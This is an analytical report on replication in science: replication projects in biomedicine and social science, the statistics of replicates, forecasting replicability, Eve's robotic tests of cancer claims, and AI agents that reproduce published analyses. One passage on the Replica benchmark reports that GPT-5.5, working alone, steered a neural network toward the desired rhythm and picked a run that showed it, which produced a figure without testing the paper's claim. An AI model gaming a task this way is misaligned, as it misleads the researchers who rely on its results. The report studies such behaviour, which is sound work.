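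The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative selected experiments from a random sample of Brazilian papers rather than from famous ones. The papers were published from 1998 to 2017 and used one of three common methods: a dye test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. Three laboratories were meant to repeat each of 60 experiments, writing their protocols without seeing the original results. They completed 143 of the 180 planned replications. A committee that did not know the outcomes judged 90 of these valid, which left 45 experiments. Only nine of the 45 gave a significant combined result in the original direction. The median difference between groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications.

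*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers as part of SCORE, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. About half of the replications succeeded, although the samples were large enough that the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting the original effect.

| Project | Significant in the original direction | Range across other ways of counting | Median effect, original and replication |
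|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer biology | 43% of 97 effects | 18% to 62% | 2.96 and 0.43 standard deviations |
| Brazilian biomedicine | 20% of 45 experiments | 22% to 44% | 80% and 8% difference |
| SCORE | 49% of 164 papers | 29% to 75% | Correlations of 0.25 and 0.10 |

The ranges are wide because they cover different definitions of success. In SCORE, the lowest rate comes from counting a replication as successful only if the original effect falls within the replication's 95% confidence interval, so a much smaller effect counts as a failure. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data and testing whether the combined result is significant. This criterion is generous because a strong original result can outweigh a replication that found nothing.

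Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, objects to averaging yes-or-no replication verdicts. If ten findings each have a 50% chance of replicating, one attempt at each will give five successes on average. Ten findings of which five always replicate and five never do will also give five, so the count can't show which kind of field produced it. Devezer concludes that such methods cannot establish that there is a replication crisis.

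The objection is a good reason not to treat 49% as a fixed property of social science, or to use the table to rank the three fields. It applies less to the finding that effects shrank in replication, which doesn't depend on classifying each replication as a success or failure. In the cancer project, 94 of the 97 replication effects were smaller than the originals. If the original estimates had been accurate, about half of the replication effects should have been larger.

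### Selective reporting and small samples

Some shrinkage is inevitable when researchers choose only positive results to repeat, because such a sample contains more lucky overestimates than underestimates. Selective reporting makes this worse. Tyner and colleagues extracted every outcome from a subsample of 200 papers and estimated that 89.6% of the outcomes were significant. Even if every hypothesis had been true, tests with 80% power would have produced significant results only 80% of the time. Some studies may have had more power, but it is hard to believe that the papers report every test their authors ran.

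Small samples add to the problem because a small experiment reaches significance only if it overestimates the effect. The original cancer experiments had a median of eight samples per effect. The 15 original animal experiments also reported few precautions against bias. Only one reported assigning animals to groups at random, and none reported blinding, which means keeping the people who measure the outcome unaware of which animals received the treatment.

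#### How many replicates a claim needs

The cell-free protein experiments that GPT-5 designed show how quickly the requirements grow. Wells with the same mixture varied by about 17%. If each of two mixtures fills *n* wells, the measured difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*), where σ is the variation between identical wells. With the usual threshold for significance, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of this happening, the true difference, δ, must be larger still, by another 0.84 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

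*n* = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)²

Detecting a true difference of 10% would take 15.7 × (17/10)², or about 45 wells per mixture. A 5% difference would take about 180, because halving the difference quadruples the number of wells.

With four wells per mixture, the same formula gives a detectable difference of about 34%, though the exact calculation for such small samples gives a figure closer to 40%. Four wells are fine for a first look at thousands of mixtures, where the aim is to find large improvements, but far too few to establish that one good mixture is 10% better than another. With 45 wells per mixture, the part of a plate that held 78 mixtures would hold about seven.

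Using four wells also leads to exaggerated claims. The standard error of the difference is 12%, so only a measured difference of about 24% or more counts as significant. If the true difference is 10%, the experiment has roughly a 13% chance of detecting it, and when it does, the measured effect is more than twice the real one. Someone who later repeats the experiment with more wells will see the effect shrink by more than half, even if no one made a mistake or committed misconduct.

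The calculation needs a realistic value for the noise, and published papers are not a reliable source for one. The Brazilian organisers chose sample sizes that should have given each replication a 95% chance of detecting the original effect. But the results typically varied almost twice as much as the original papers had reported, and more than three times as much in the gene activity experiments. The required *n* grows with the square of the noise, so if the noise is three times the estimate, the experiment needs nine times as many samples as planned. Some of the failures in that project were therefore inconclusive. When the organisers counted only the experiments with enough power given the noise they observed, the share that were significant in the original direction was still only 26%, up from 20%.

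### Errors that repetition does not remove

More replicates help only with errors that differ from one run to the next. Suppose a robot takes a compound from a single bottle whose label overstates the concentration. Every treated well then gets too little, and averaging more wells gives a more precise version of the wrong answer. If *r* is the random error of one well and *s* is the error that all the wells share, the typical error of an average over *n* wells is

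√(*s*² + *r*²/*n*)

If the random error in each well (*r*) is 17% and the error shared by all wells using the same bottle (*s*) is 5%, the error in the average is 9.9% with four wells, 5.6% with 45 and 5.0% with a thousand. After a few dozen wells, opening a new bottle would reduce the error more than adding wells from the same one.

Shared errors also weaken the earlier calculation, which assumed independent tests when it found that two positives made a claim 97% likely. If one false claim in 100 has a flaw in its experiment that always gives a positive result, and random errors account for the rest of the 5% false positive rate, two positives raise a prior of 10% to only 86%. A third positive would take the claim above 99% if the tests were independent, but here it leaves the claim at about 85%, because nearly all the false claims that pass three tests have the flaw and would pass any number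 of repeats.

Adam's result on the gene YIL033C probably belongs to this class, as do the A-Lab's disordered powders. Errington, Mathur and colleagues warn that a design flaw shared by an original experiment and its replications could invalidate all of them. A successful replication is good evidence that the effect will appear again under the same conditions, but much weaker evidence for the explanation.

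The value of repeated runs therefore depends on what they have in common. Wells on one plate also share the day, the batch of cells and the reagents. For a claim about a type of cell, 45 wells filled from one flask may be closer to one observation than to 45. Biologists often disagree about what counts as a replicate. In the Brazilian project, the organisers wanted cell samples from separate rounds of growth or separate groups of animals, but many laboratories counted replicates in other ways. The committee rejected 12 replications for this reason alone. Repeating the work on another day removes some shared errors, and using another laboratory removes more. Catching a flaw in the logic of the test requires measuring the effect by a different method.

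### When the replication is at fault

A replication may also fail because of problems introduced by moving the experiment to another laboratory. Papers often leave out important details. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were publicly available for only four of the 193 experiments the cancer project planned to repeat. Experts had reviewed the project's protocols, but two thirds still needed changes after laboratory work began. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes 11 papers whose planned replications were never completed, in some cases because of ordinary technical problems.

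Living materials also make replication difficult. Cell lines mutate as they divide, so two laboratories that buy the same line and grow it for years may end up with cells that respond differently to the same drug. Brazilian teams often found that cells would not grow under the published conditions. They departed from their registered protocols in 95% of replications.

Perhaps only a finding's original authors have the skill to make the experiment work, as its defenders sometimes argue, but when researchers tested this idea in psychology, the results did not support it. Critics had blamed flawed protocols for some failures in an earlier replication project, so another team revised those protocols with advice from experts and the original authors. The findings replicated no better than before.

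The Brazilian data partly support both sides. Original results differed from the replications by more than the replications differed from each other, typically by a factor of about 1.2. Something about the published results was therefore unusual, and selective reporting is an obvious possible explanation. But the replications also disagreed among themselves, even though the laboratories had no stake in the outcome. Excluding the replications that the committee considered invalid hardly changed the success rate.

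The cancer project contains a similar hint. Seven of its 97 replications found a significant effect in the opposite direction, while chance should have produced about two or three if the original effects were absent. This is weak evidence because several effects can come from one experiment. A real effect that reverses from one laboratory to another would suggest that the result depends on some condition neither laboratory recorded.

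A replication's result also depends on how many attempts the replicators get. These projects mostly fixed a protocol in advance and ran it once, which is likely to underestimate how many findings are repeatable, because a team rarely masters an unfamiliar method on the first try. Ordinary laboratories tend to adjust a method until it works, which has the opposite bias because people usually stop adjusting when they get the result they expected. A fair compromise is to practise on a control with a known outcome, then fix the protocol and run the real test.

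In social science, it can be unclear how to repeat a study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of US political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama himself or about any sitting president. Calling the new study a replication assumes that its differences from the original don't matter, which may not be true.

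### Forecasting which claims will fail

Replication is slow, so reliable forecasts would show which claims to test first. People are moderately good at predicting which claims will replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports on two groups that forecast whether findings from 3,000 papers would replicate, as part of SCORE. One group bet on the outcomes in prediction markets, and the other held a structured discussion of each claim before giving estimates. On 37 claims with completed replications, the markets' forecasts were right 73% of the time and the discussion group's 68%. The New York Times (2026) reported that experts were right about three quarters of the time on 132 replications.

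Forecasts that a replication will fail seem to be more reliable than forecasts that it will succeed. The blog Replication Index summarises four earlier prediction markets covering 103 studies. When traders expected a replication to fail, they were right in 28 of 31 cases, and when they expected success, they were right in 47 of 72. These traders were too optimistic, as were the researchers who made forecasts for the Brazilian project. The Brazilian forecasts still correlated moderately (0.46) with the strength of the evidence from the replications.

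Predicting whether a claim will replicate may not require special knowledge. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) found no significant difference in accuracy between experts and novices who judged claims from preprints about COVID-19. This may not carry over to laboratory biology, where an outsider has little sense of which results are surprising.

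#### Forecasts by AI

*Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that when SCORE tried three automated forecasting systems, they could not separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. An earlier abstract, from the conference Metascience 2019, had described an AI model that forecast replication as accurately as prediction markets.

Some positive results also look weaker next to a simple baseline. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had language models play the participants in 14 behavioural studies and checked whether the simulated answers supported the original finding. The best model achieved an F1 score of 77%, which combines the share of its positive predictions that were right with the share of real positives it found. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so if "replicates"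 counts as the positive answer, a program that always gave that answer would score 78%.

Researchers trained software agents on 402 past replications and had them trade on 30 new claims, in some markets alone and in others alongside people. In a public review of the study, *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that the agents on their own predicted success for all 30. Mixed markets often had smaller errors, but with only five claims in each field, the differences could easily be due to chance.

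The best current evidence comes from a public competition run since 2025 by the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit that also coordinated SCORE's replications. Teams submit a probability for each claim before they know the outcome. The organisers use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

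*Predicting Replicability Challenge* describes a contest in which teams' programs predicted whether claims would replicate. None of the ten teams in the first round beat the baseline of 0.25 on 132 claims, but all 15 in the second round did, on 130 claims. Median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. In the second round, 78% of the claims that the programs rated in their top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. The third round used 41 claims about health behaviour, and only eight of the 15 teams beat the baseline. The top and bottom fifths still differed clearly, at 61% and 29%, but the programs were overconfident about the claims they rated highest. This may be partly because fewer claims replicated than in the earlier rounds, from which the teams had learned what to expect.

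Forecasts like these are much weaker evidence than a good experiment. In round two, 55% of all the claims replicated, so ranking in the top fifth multiplied a claim's odds of replication by about 2.9. In round three, the factor was about 1.8. A positive result from a test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16.

Even so, a factor of 2.9 would help a laboratory decide what to test. If a program could sort the 10,000 AI hypotheses, of which 1% are true, as well as the round-two programs sorted published claims, the top fifth would contain about 57 of the 100 true hypotheses. A laboratory that tested only those 2,000 would do 80% less work, and about 32% of its positive results would be true, compared with 14% if it tested everything. It would also miss the other 43 true hypotheses. It is doubtful that any program can do this for new hypotheses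 in biology or chemistry, since these programs were trained on published social science and already did worse on health behaviour in the third round.

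## Robots that repeat published experiments

Forecasts can help a laboratory decide which experiments to repeat, but it still has to run them. In the manual cancer biology project, a replication took 197 weeks on average, from choosing the paper to publishing the result. A faster robot would not supply the details missing from published papers. Errington and colleagues could not design a protocol for any of the 193 planned experiments from the published paper alone. They had to ask the original authors for details, and for 32% of the experiments the authors gave no help or did not reply.

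In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) tested 74 published statements about how a compound changes the activity of a gene in breast cancer cells. They used Eve, a robot that King's group had built to search for drugs, and did not copy the original experiments.

### From 12,260 papers to 74 statements

The software started with 12,260 open-access papers on breast cancer. It searched them for trigger words such as "inhibits" together with the names of chemicals and genes, and turned each hit into a statement of the form "compound X raises (or lowers) gene Y". This gave about 35,925 statements.

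The researchers kept statements about gene expression (how actively a cell uses a gene) and about genes that appear in two computer models of breast cancer. They then picked compounds by hand, preferring cheap ones that were cancer drugs, candidate cancer drugs or common dietary supplements. Curcumin, from turmeric, appears in 13 of the 74 statements.

### How Eve tested a statement

1. The robots exposed cells to 10 micromolar of the compound for 24 hours. They used two breast cancer cell lines: MCF7, which has oestrogen receptors, and MDA-MB-231, which does not.
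2. They washed and broke open the cells in three wells and pooled the contents. A fourth well showed whether the compound was killing the cells.
3. A PCR machine copied the gene's RNA in repeated cycles, each of which roughly doubles the amount. The more RNA the cells contained, the fewer cycles the machine needed to detect it.
4. The analysis compared the result with a reference sample and with a control gene called GUSB. If the compound makes a gene need one extra cycle relative to GUSB, its expression has halved.

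Two teams ran the experiments months apart in the same laboratory, using closely related protocols, so each statement could be tested up to four times. People still added some reagents by hand. Eve did not choose any experiments, because the hypotheses came from the literature.

To decide whether a change was significant, Roper and colleagues used a sign test, which counts how many replicates went up and how many went down. If the compound has no effect, each replicate is like a coin flip. The probability that at least *k* out of *n* replicates agree, in either direction, is

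*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* replicates from *n*, and *k* is more than half of *n*. If nine out of nine replicates go down, *p* is 2/512, or about 0.4%. The test makes few assumptions about the data, but it ignores the size of the change, so a tiny consistent drop counts as much as a large one.

### What the tests found

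| Verdict in the study | What it required | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | A significant change for at least one team in at least one cell line, in either direction | 43 |
| Reproducible | A significant change in the published direction, in the original cell line | 6 |
| Robust (minor) | Published for MCF7 and confirmed in MDA-MB-231 | 4 |
| Robust (major) | Published for other cells and confirmed in either line | 12 |

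The last three rows add up to the 22 confirmed statements in the study's summary. One statement, that the drug SAHA lowers the gene CCND1, appears twice, so there are 21 distinct confirmed statements.

The word "repeatable" is misleading here, because the change did not have to match the published one. For example, the 43 repeatable statements include one about etoposide, a chemotherapy drug that lowered p53 in all four tests, although the original paper described an increase (in a variant of p53).

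### Do the directions agree more often than coin flips?

The counts and estimates in this part are this report's calculations from the published table of significant results. Roper and colleagues do not make this comparison.

Of the 43 significant statements, 35 allow a clear comparison with the direction that human readers found in the original papers. The effect went in the published direction in 22 of these and the other way in 13. The 22 include one statement about modified MCF7 cells that the study leaves out of its confirmed list, and they count SAHA once. Coin flips would give 17.5 matches on average and 22 or more about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the tests agree with the literature at all.

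The second team's results in MCF7 weaken it further, because 20 of its 21 significant effects were decreases. The team found a decrease in all 12 cases where the published claim was a decrease, but found an increase in only one of the six where the claim was an increase. The compounds may really suppress most of these genes at that dose, but a technical fault could produce the same pattern. If GUSB read too low in the reference sample, nearly every other gene would seem to fall after treatment. Most of the published claims were decreases too, so many matches would occur whether or not the claims were true. Pairing the 35 published directions with the 35 measured ones at random would give about 19 matches, not much below the actual 22.

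#### False positives from four tests

A compound with no effect has a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result in four independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate. If none of the 74 statements were true, about 14 would still look repeatable, and about seven of those would show an effect in the published direction.

The actual threshold seems to have been looser in some tests. The printed p-values match the probability of one exact outcome in one direction. For caffeic acid and p53, for example, the printed value of 0.044 is the chance of exactly eight increases in ten replicates. Adding the chances of nine or ten increases, and of eight or more decreases, gives 0.109, which is not significant. Using the probability of one exact outcome produces a false positive rate between about 2% and 11% for tests with five to 12 replicates. At 10%, about 25 of the 74 statements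 would look repeatable by chance. With the standard two-sided test, seven of the 43 lose significance, including five of the confirmed ones.

The replicates were probably not independent either. The smallest p-value corresponds to 15 decreases in 15 replicates, but the methods section describes only three repeat experiments. Unless some tests had more repeats than that, the analysis must have counted several readings of the same pooled cells as independent results. With only three independent experiments, a two-sided sign test cannot give a p-value below 0.25.

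Even so, 43 is well above the 14 to 25 expected by chance, so many of the effects probably reflect something real about the cells or the equipment. But real effects do not necessarily support the published claims. If effects unrelated to those claims are equally likely to go up or down, about 13 of the 22 matches were probably luck, because there were 13 mismatches. That leaves about nine real confirmations out of 74, with a margin of error that includes zero.

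#### Disagreement between the two teams

The second team found 40 significant effects and the first team only 11. The second team seems to have had more replicates in at least some tests, which may explain part of the gap. Only two effects were significant for both teams: SAHA lowering CCND1, which agrees with the literature, and etoposide lowering p53, which does not. In the University of Cambridge press release, King said the most important difference they found was that "it matters who does the experiment", which is surprising because both teams used the same robot.

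Some findings are much stronger than the average. SAHA lowered CCND1 in all four tests. The breast cancer drug fulvestrant raised expression of the gene ERBB3 in MCF7 cells in all 11 replicates, even though almost everything else in that set of tests went down. It had no significant effect in MDA-MB-231 cells, as expected, because fulvestrant acts on the oestrogen receptor, which those cells lack.

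A control group of statements would have made the overall result much easier to interpret. The researchers could have mixed in random pairs of the same compounds and genes without telling the teams which pairs came from papers. If 25% of the random pairs had also been "confirmed", a 30% rate for published statements would mean little.

### What Roper and colleagues conclude

Roper and colleagues conclude that semi-automated testing of published claims is already possible and that a larger version could produce a substantial body of reliable knowledge. Their study supports the claim that such testing is possible, but a larger version would need better statistics to produce reliable knowledge. With the same rules, it would mostly produce more verdicts of uncertain value.

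The researchers are cautious about the statements that were not confirmed. Their MCF7 cells may have differed from those in the original papers. Some papers measured the protein that a gene encodes, whereas Eve measured RNA, and protein and RNA levels do not always rise and fall together. Eve also used the same dose and exposure time for every compound, although one of the original papers had found that resveratrol could raise or lower expression of the gene TXNIP depending on the concentration. The researchers also note that they tested only one simple kind of statement, in two cell lines from one type of cancer.

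Chalmers and Cambridge both publicized the study as covering 74 papers, and Chalmers announced that "only one third" of the results could be reproduced. The 74 statements actually came from 64 papers, and Eve did not repeat any paper's full experiment. The fraction is therefore not an estimate of how much of the breast cancer literature is wrong.

The study also presents some findings as new. For two of the confirmed statements, the original authors had reported that the effect was not significant. In two other cases, the text-mining software extracted a claim that the paper did not make, that the plant compound silibinin lowers a gene's expression, and the tests then found that decrease. Roper and colleagues call these serendipitous discoveries. Both results come from the second team's tests in MCF7, where nearly every significant effect was a decrease, so they need checking with another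 method.

### Is $278 per statement a fair comparison?

Roper and colleagues estimate that testing the rest of the 35,925 statements would take five years and cost about $10 million, or $278 per statement. They compare this with the manual cancer biology project, which cost $52,574 per completed paper, 189 times as much.

Testing a statement means measuring one gene's response to one compound with a standard protocol, whereas completing a paper meant repeating several of its main experiments, sometimes in animals, after writing to its authors and putting the protocols through peer review.

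The manual figure also seems to be mislabeled, since Errington and colleagues put the cost per experiment at about $53,000. At $52,574 each, the 50 completed experiments cost about $2.6 million, or $114,000 for each of the 23 papers. The experiments measured 158 effects, at about $17,000 each. An effect is the closest equivalent to one of Eve's statements, so a fairer cost ratio is about 60. Some of the remaining difference is the cost of following the original experiment closely, which Eve did not do.

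The $278 is also a projection, and Roper and colleagues do not report what the 74 tests cost. Those tests took about 18 months. Finishing the rest in five years would mean working about 145 times as fast, which they describe as "straightforward up-scale engineering". Many of the statements may not be testable this way. The researchers' filters classed only 9,393 of them as about gene expression, and only 2,172 involved a chemical they knew they could buy. Automation probably makes simple tests much cheaper, but the study does not establish by how much.

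### What has happened since 2022

No later robotic study appears to have tested as many statements as the 74 that Eve tested. In his August 2026 survey, King still cites the Eve study as the demonstration that such testing is feasible, and describes a large-scale system that has yet to be built. The system would extract claims from papers and rank them by importance, uncertainty and feasibility. Several automated laboratories would then test the chosen claims, and the system would update each claim's probability and publish every outcome, including inconclusive ones.

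Most of the progress has been in making protocols portable. King cites a yeast protocol in which cells are incubated "with shaking overnight", which could mean 20 or 400 revolutions per minute, for anything from 12 to 24 hours. In chemistry, a language called XDL describes a synthesis precisely enough for different machines to carry it out. King reports that in 2026, AI agents extracted reaction procedures from papers, translated them into XDL, corrected steps that the equipment could not perform, and sent the result to a robot for testing. This is close to automated replication, but of chemical recipes rather than claims about cells. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) notes that putting such systems into practice still takes a lot of engineering beyond automating the written protocol.

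Cloud laboratories seem well suited to replication, because anyone with access could rerun a stored experiment. Carnegie Mellon University has built one for academic users, partly to improve reproducibility. But a second run in the same facility may repeat any error in its instruments, software or reagents. Users also have to ship in any unusual samples and can only run procedures that the facility's equipment supports.

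Running the same protocol at several automated sites would be a better check. The software system IvoryOS has provided a common interface for six different self-driving laboratories. This shows that it can control different equipment, but not that the laboratories get the same answer to a scientific question. The best multi-site result so far in this area may be the cell-free protein recipe that Olsen and colleagues had made at three sites, but people prepared the materials.

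*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a formal rule for comparing results between sites. The sites would record units, versions and calibration in a shared format, and record local changes and the operators' work separately. A second site would then run the workflow on reference samples or matched materials, and its result would have to fall within a margin set in advance. Under this rule, agreement would be a sign that the workflow transferred properly, but would not confirm the scientific claim.

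King warns that several laboratories with the same software defect can all reproduce the same false result. Identical code makes disagreements between sites easier to trace, but it also makes agreement less convincing. It would be sensible to run identical protocols on a sample with a known answer first, to check that the sites work, and then test the claim itself with different equipment and methods.

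Recent public projects have focused on infrastructure. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) cites a project at the US standards agency NIST on standards for modular autonomous laboratories, and another at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on connecting scientific facilities. Both could make replication across sites easier, but neither is a programme for repeating published claims. Apparently no one has funded the $10 million programme that Roper and colleagues proposed. Funders can also pay for replication as part of new research. DARPA, which helped fund the Eve study, did this in its Friend or Foe programme by reserving part of the budget for independent verification.

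## AI agents that rerun published analyses

Nobody needs a robot to find some of the flaws in the Eve study, because its wrong p-values show up when someone redoes the arithmetic. AI agents now do this kind of checking on thousands of papers at a time. They collect no new data, so their work is computational reproduction rather than replication, and it covers three tasks:

| Task | What the agent gets | What it does | What the verdict is |
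|---|---|---|---|
| Running supplied code | Paper, data and code | Runs the code and compares the output with the printed numbers | Match or mismatch |
| Rebuilding the analysis | Description of the methods, and data | Writes its own code from the description | Whether the description leads to the published result |
| Searching for errors | Paper, sometimes with data and code | Looks for faulty statistics, logic or reporting | A list of suspected errors |

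### Running the authors' own code

Leading economics and political science journals require authors to post a replication package, which contains the data and code behind an article. An agent has to work out which script produces which table, install the right software, run the script and compare each result with the article. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) uses a language model to coordinate these steps, which vary from package to package, and ordinary programs to do the calculations.

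AI agents that rerun published analyses usually reproduce the results. One workflow fully reproduced 237 of the 251 political science studies whose replication packages were accessible, or 94.4%. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) describes agents that ran the original code for 301 results with a printed value and matched it exactly for 279. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports a similar rate from earlier checks by people, with over 85% of results from 110 economics and political science papers fully reproducible.

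The largest project so far seems to contradict these figures. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran their agents on 4,452 packages from the five top-ranked general economics journals. (Schwartz did the work as a contractor for Anthropic.) The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

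Much of the gap could come from what each project counts. An article with one wrong number in an appendix table counts towards the 3,460 the same as an article whose main result could not be reproduced. If each article and its appendix report 150 numbers, and each number has an independent 1% chance of a discrepancy, then 78% of articles (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰) would have at least one discrepancy and be flagged, even though 99% of the numbers were right.

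The 3,460 flags are also unconfirmed. Schwartz and colleagues use reproduction partly to check that the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, so a mismatch can come from the agent's own error. They say the work is ongoing and that less of the computing is finished for appendices than for articles. Their total therefore doesn't measure the share of economics articles that are wrong, or even the share with a mistake that matters.

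The workflow also tested robustness by removing small amounts of data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, dropping a single unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. This is less serious than it sounds, because an estimate close to zero can easily double or change sign, and an article with dozens of estimates is more likely to contain a fragile one. The results are most useful for checking whether a particular estimate depends on one observation.

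### Starting from the final data or the raw data

People who checked a smaller set of papers did sort the problems by severity. The Institute for Replication worked with the journal *Psychological Science*, and 67 independent teams reproduced 64 of its recent articles. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that the teams found at least one coding or reporting problem in about 63% of cases. Of those, 59.5% had only minor problems. The other 40.5%, about a quarter of all cases, had a problem that could affect the estimates, their significance or their interpretation.

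The success rate depended heavily on where the teams started:

| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partially | Not reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| The raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

Researchers exclude participants, construct variables and correct entries to turn raw data into the final dataset. Code that starts from the final dataset will reproduce any error made in these steps. Raw data and the scripts for cleaning them were each fully available for only 46.3% of articles, and a better AI model can't recover files that weren't shared.

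The success rates of 58% for psychology and 94% for political science do not show that agents are better than people at rerunning analyses, because the papers differ and the definitions of success may too. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared the three kinds of team directly. Human-only teams found significantly more major errors than AI-assisted or AI-led teams. However, an early version of the paper dates from January 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the ranking may no longer hold.

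Checking articles against their preregistered plans, one of the tasks in the psychology project, looks well suited to agents because it mostly involves comparing two documents. Of 50 articles with a preregistered study, 42 departed from the plan in some way, and 17 of those 42 disclosed none of their departures, so a reader would have to consult the plan to find them.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

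An agent that writes its own code is less likely to repeat a bug in the original code, so agreement with the published result is stronger evidence than a successful rerun of that code. This holds only if the agent doesn't know the published result, because otherwise it could keep adjusting its code until it got the same number. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) prevented this by giving agents the data and an extracted description of the methods, but no access to the paper, its code or its results. A separate program then compared the tables cell by cell.

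A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match, because the agent may have made a mistake, the description of the method may leave out a step, or the published number may be wrong. Kohler and colleagues used 48 papers that people had already reproduced, which makes errors in the published numbers less likely. They also added a step that traces each discrepancy to its cause.

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) shows how often a rebuilt analysis can fail to match the published result. A multiverse analysis repeats a study under many defensible choices of sample and method. Agents first had to rebuild each paper's sample and main estimate, and the audit figures imply that about 315 papers went through this step. For 271 of them, the rebuilt estimate was neither within 10% of the published one nor equal to it after rounding.

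Another agent examined those 271 and found more than minor errors in only 24. After corrections, 14 of the 24 passed. For the other 247, the auditing agent may have missed a mistake, the databases may have changed since publication, or the papers may not describe their samples precisely enough. Imprecise descriptions are probably a large part of the explanation, because a reviewing agent found fixable gaps between the rebuilt sample and the paper's rules in 246 papers, and some gaps remained in 115 of them. Constructing the sample was also the weak point in the psychology project. It would therefore be wrong to say that 271 finance papers had failed.

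An agent that can rebuild an analysis from its source databases can also run it on data from later years, which makes the check a replication as well as a reproduction. Schwartz and colleagues cite a project by Muravyev that rebuilt the main results of 1,328 finance articles and re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original period.

#### Training an agent to rebuild figures

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent specifically for this kind of work. Their set of tasks, Replica, consists of 310 figures from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. Each task works as follows:

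1. Software removes one results figure from the paper.
2. The agent gets the rest of the paper, internet access, a seventh of a graphics processor and 60 minutes to recreate the figure by running the experiment. If the full experiment would take too long, it has to design a faithful smaller version.
3. A language model writes a marking scheme for that paper without seeing the missing figure.
4. A second model, GPT-5.5, inspects the agent's code, its actions and the original figure. It gives up to one point each for how closely the figure matches, how well it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, use of computing time, and integrity. The average is the score.

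The researchers used 242 machine learning tasks to train Faraday, an agent with 27 billion parameters that directs the much larger GPT-5.5 as a coding assistant. They kept 68 tasks from other sciences for testing. Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Its average score on the test tasks was 6% better than Claude's and 8% better than that of GPT-5.5 working alone.

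The difference is clearest in a task about training a small neural network to produce a regular rhythm. The network failed to learn at first. When Faraday's coding assistant tried to configure the network by hand, Faraday stopped the assistant and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the rhythm and then selected a version that showed it. The two approaches produced similar figures, but only Faraday's tested the paper's claim.

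The scores are reliable only if the judge is. Falck and colleagues had experts rank attempts at the same task and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ. Without ties, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of pairs in the same order. The judge and the experts had a τ of 0.19, so they agreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Two experts agreed on about 65%. The judge agreed with itself on 83% when run twice, but it could be repeating the same errors. The researchers had picked tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be better.

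Experts also preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, but all 41 were cases in which the judge had rated Faraday far ahead. Falck and colleagues therefore say the comparisons cannot show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

A Replica score measures the agent's performance, not the quality of the paper, since a low score may only mean that the agent needed more than an hour. The agent can repeat the experiment only because machine learning experiments run on computers. Training a network again produces new data, so this is closer to replication than anything an agent could do with a cell biology paper.

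Even in machine learning, a paper's low reproduction score needs checking, because missing materials can cause it as well as problems with the claims. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes a company's audit of papers selected for talks at the conference ICML. Among 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. Some failures came from missing files, and four papers relied on models no longer online. Other failures were more serious. One paper's main selling point was that its method trains 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure was 6.31% in the released version.

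### Searching papers for errors

An error search should be measured by both recall (the share of real errors that the checker finds) and precision (the share of its flags that are right). Recall alone is not enough, because a checker that flags every sentence has perfect recall but is useless.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) used a benchmark of errors in public policy studies, CRED, to measure recall, the share of known errors a model finds. They needed it because their project had used AI to generate 1,000 such studies, too many to check by hand. In early 2025, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors in papers with a single known error. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall fell by a factor of about 90 in a year (*Verifying the Verifiers*).

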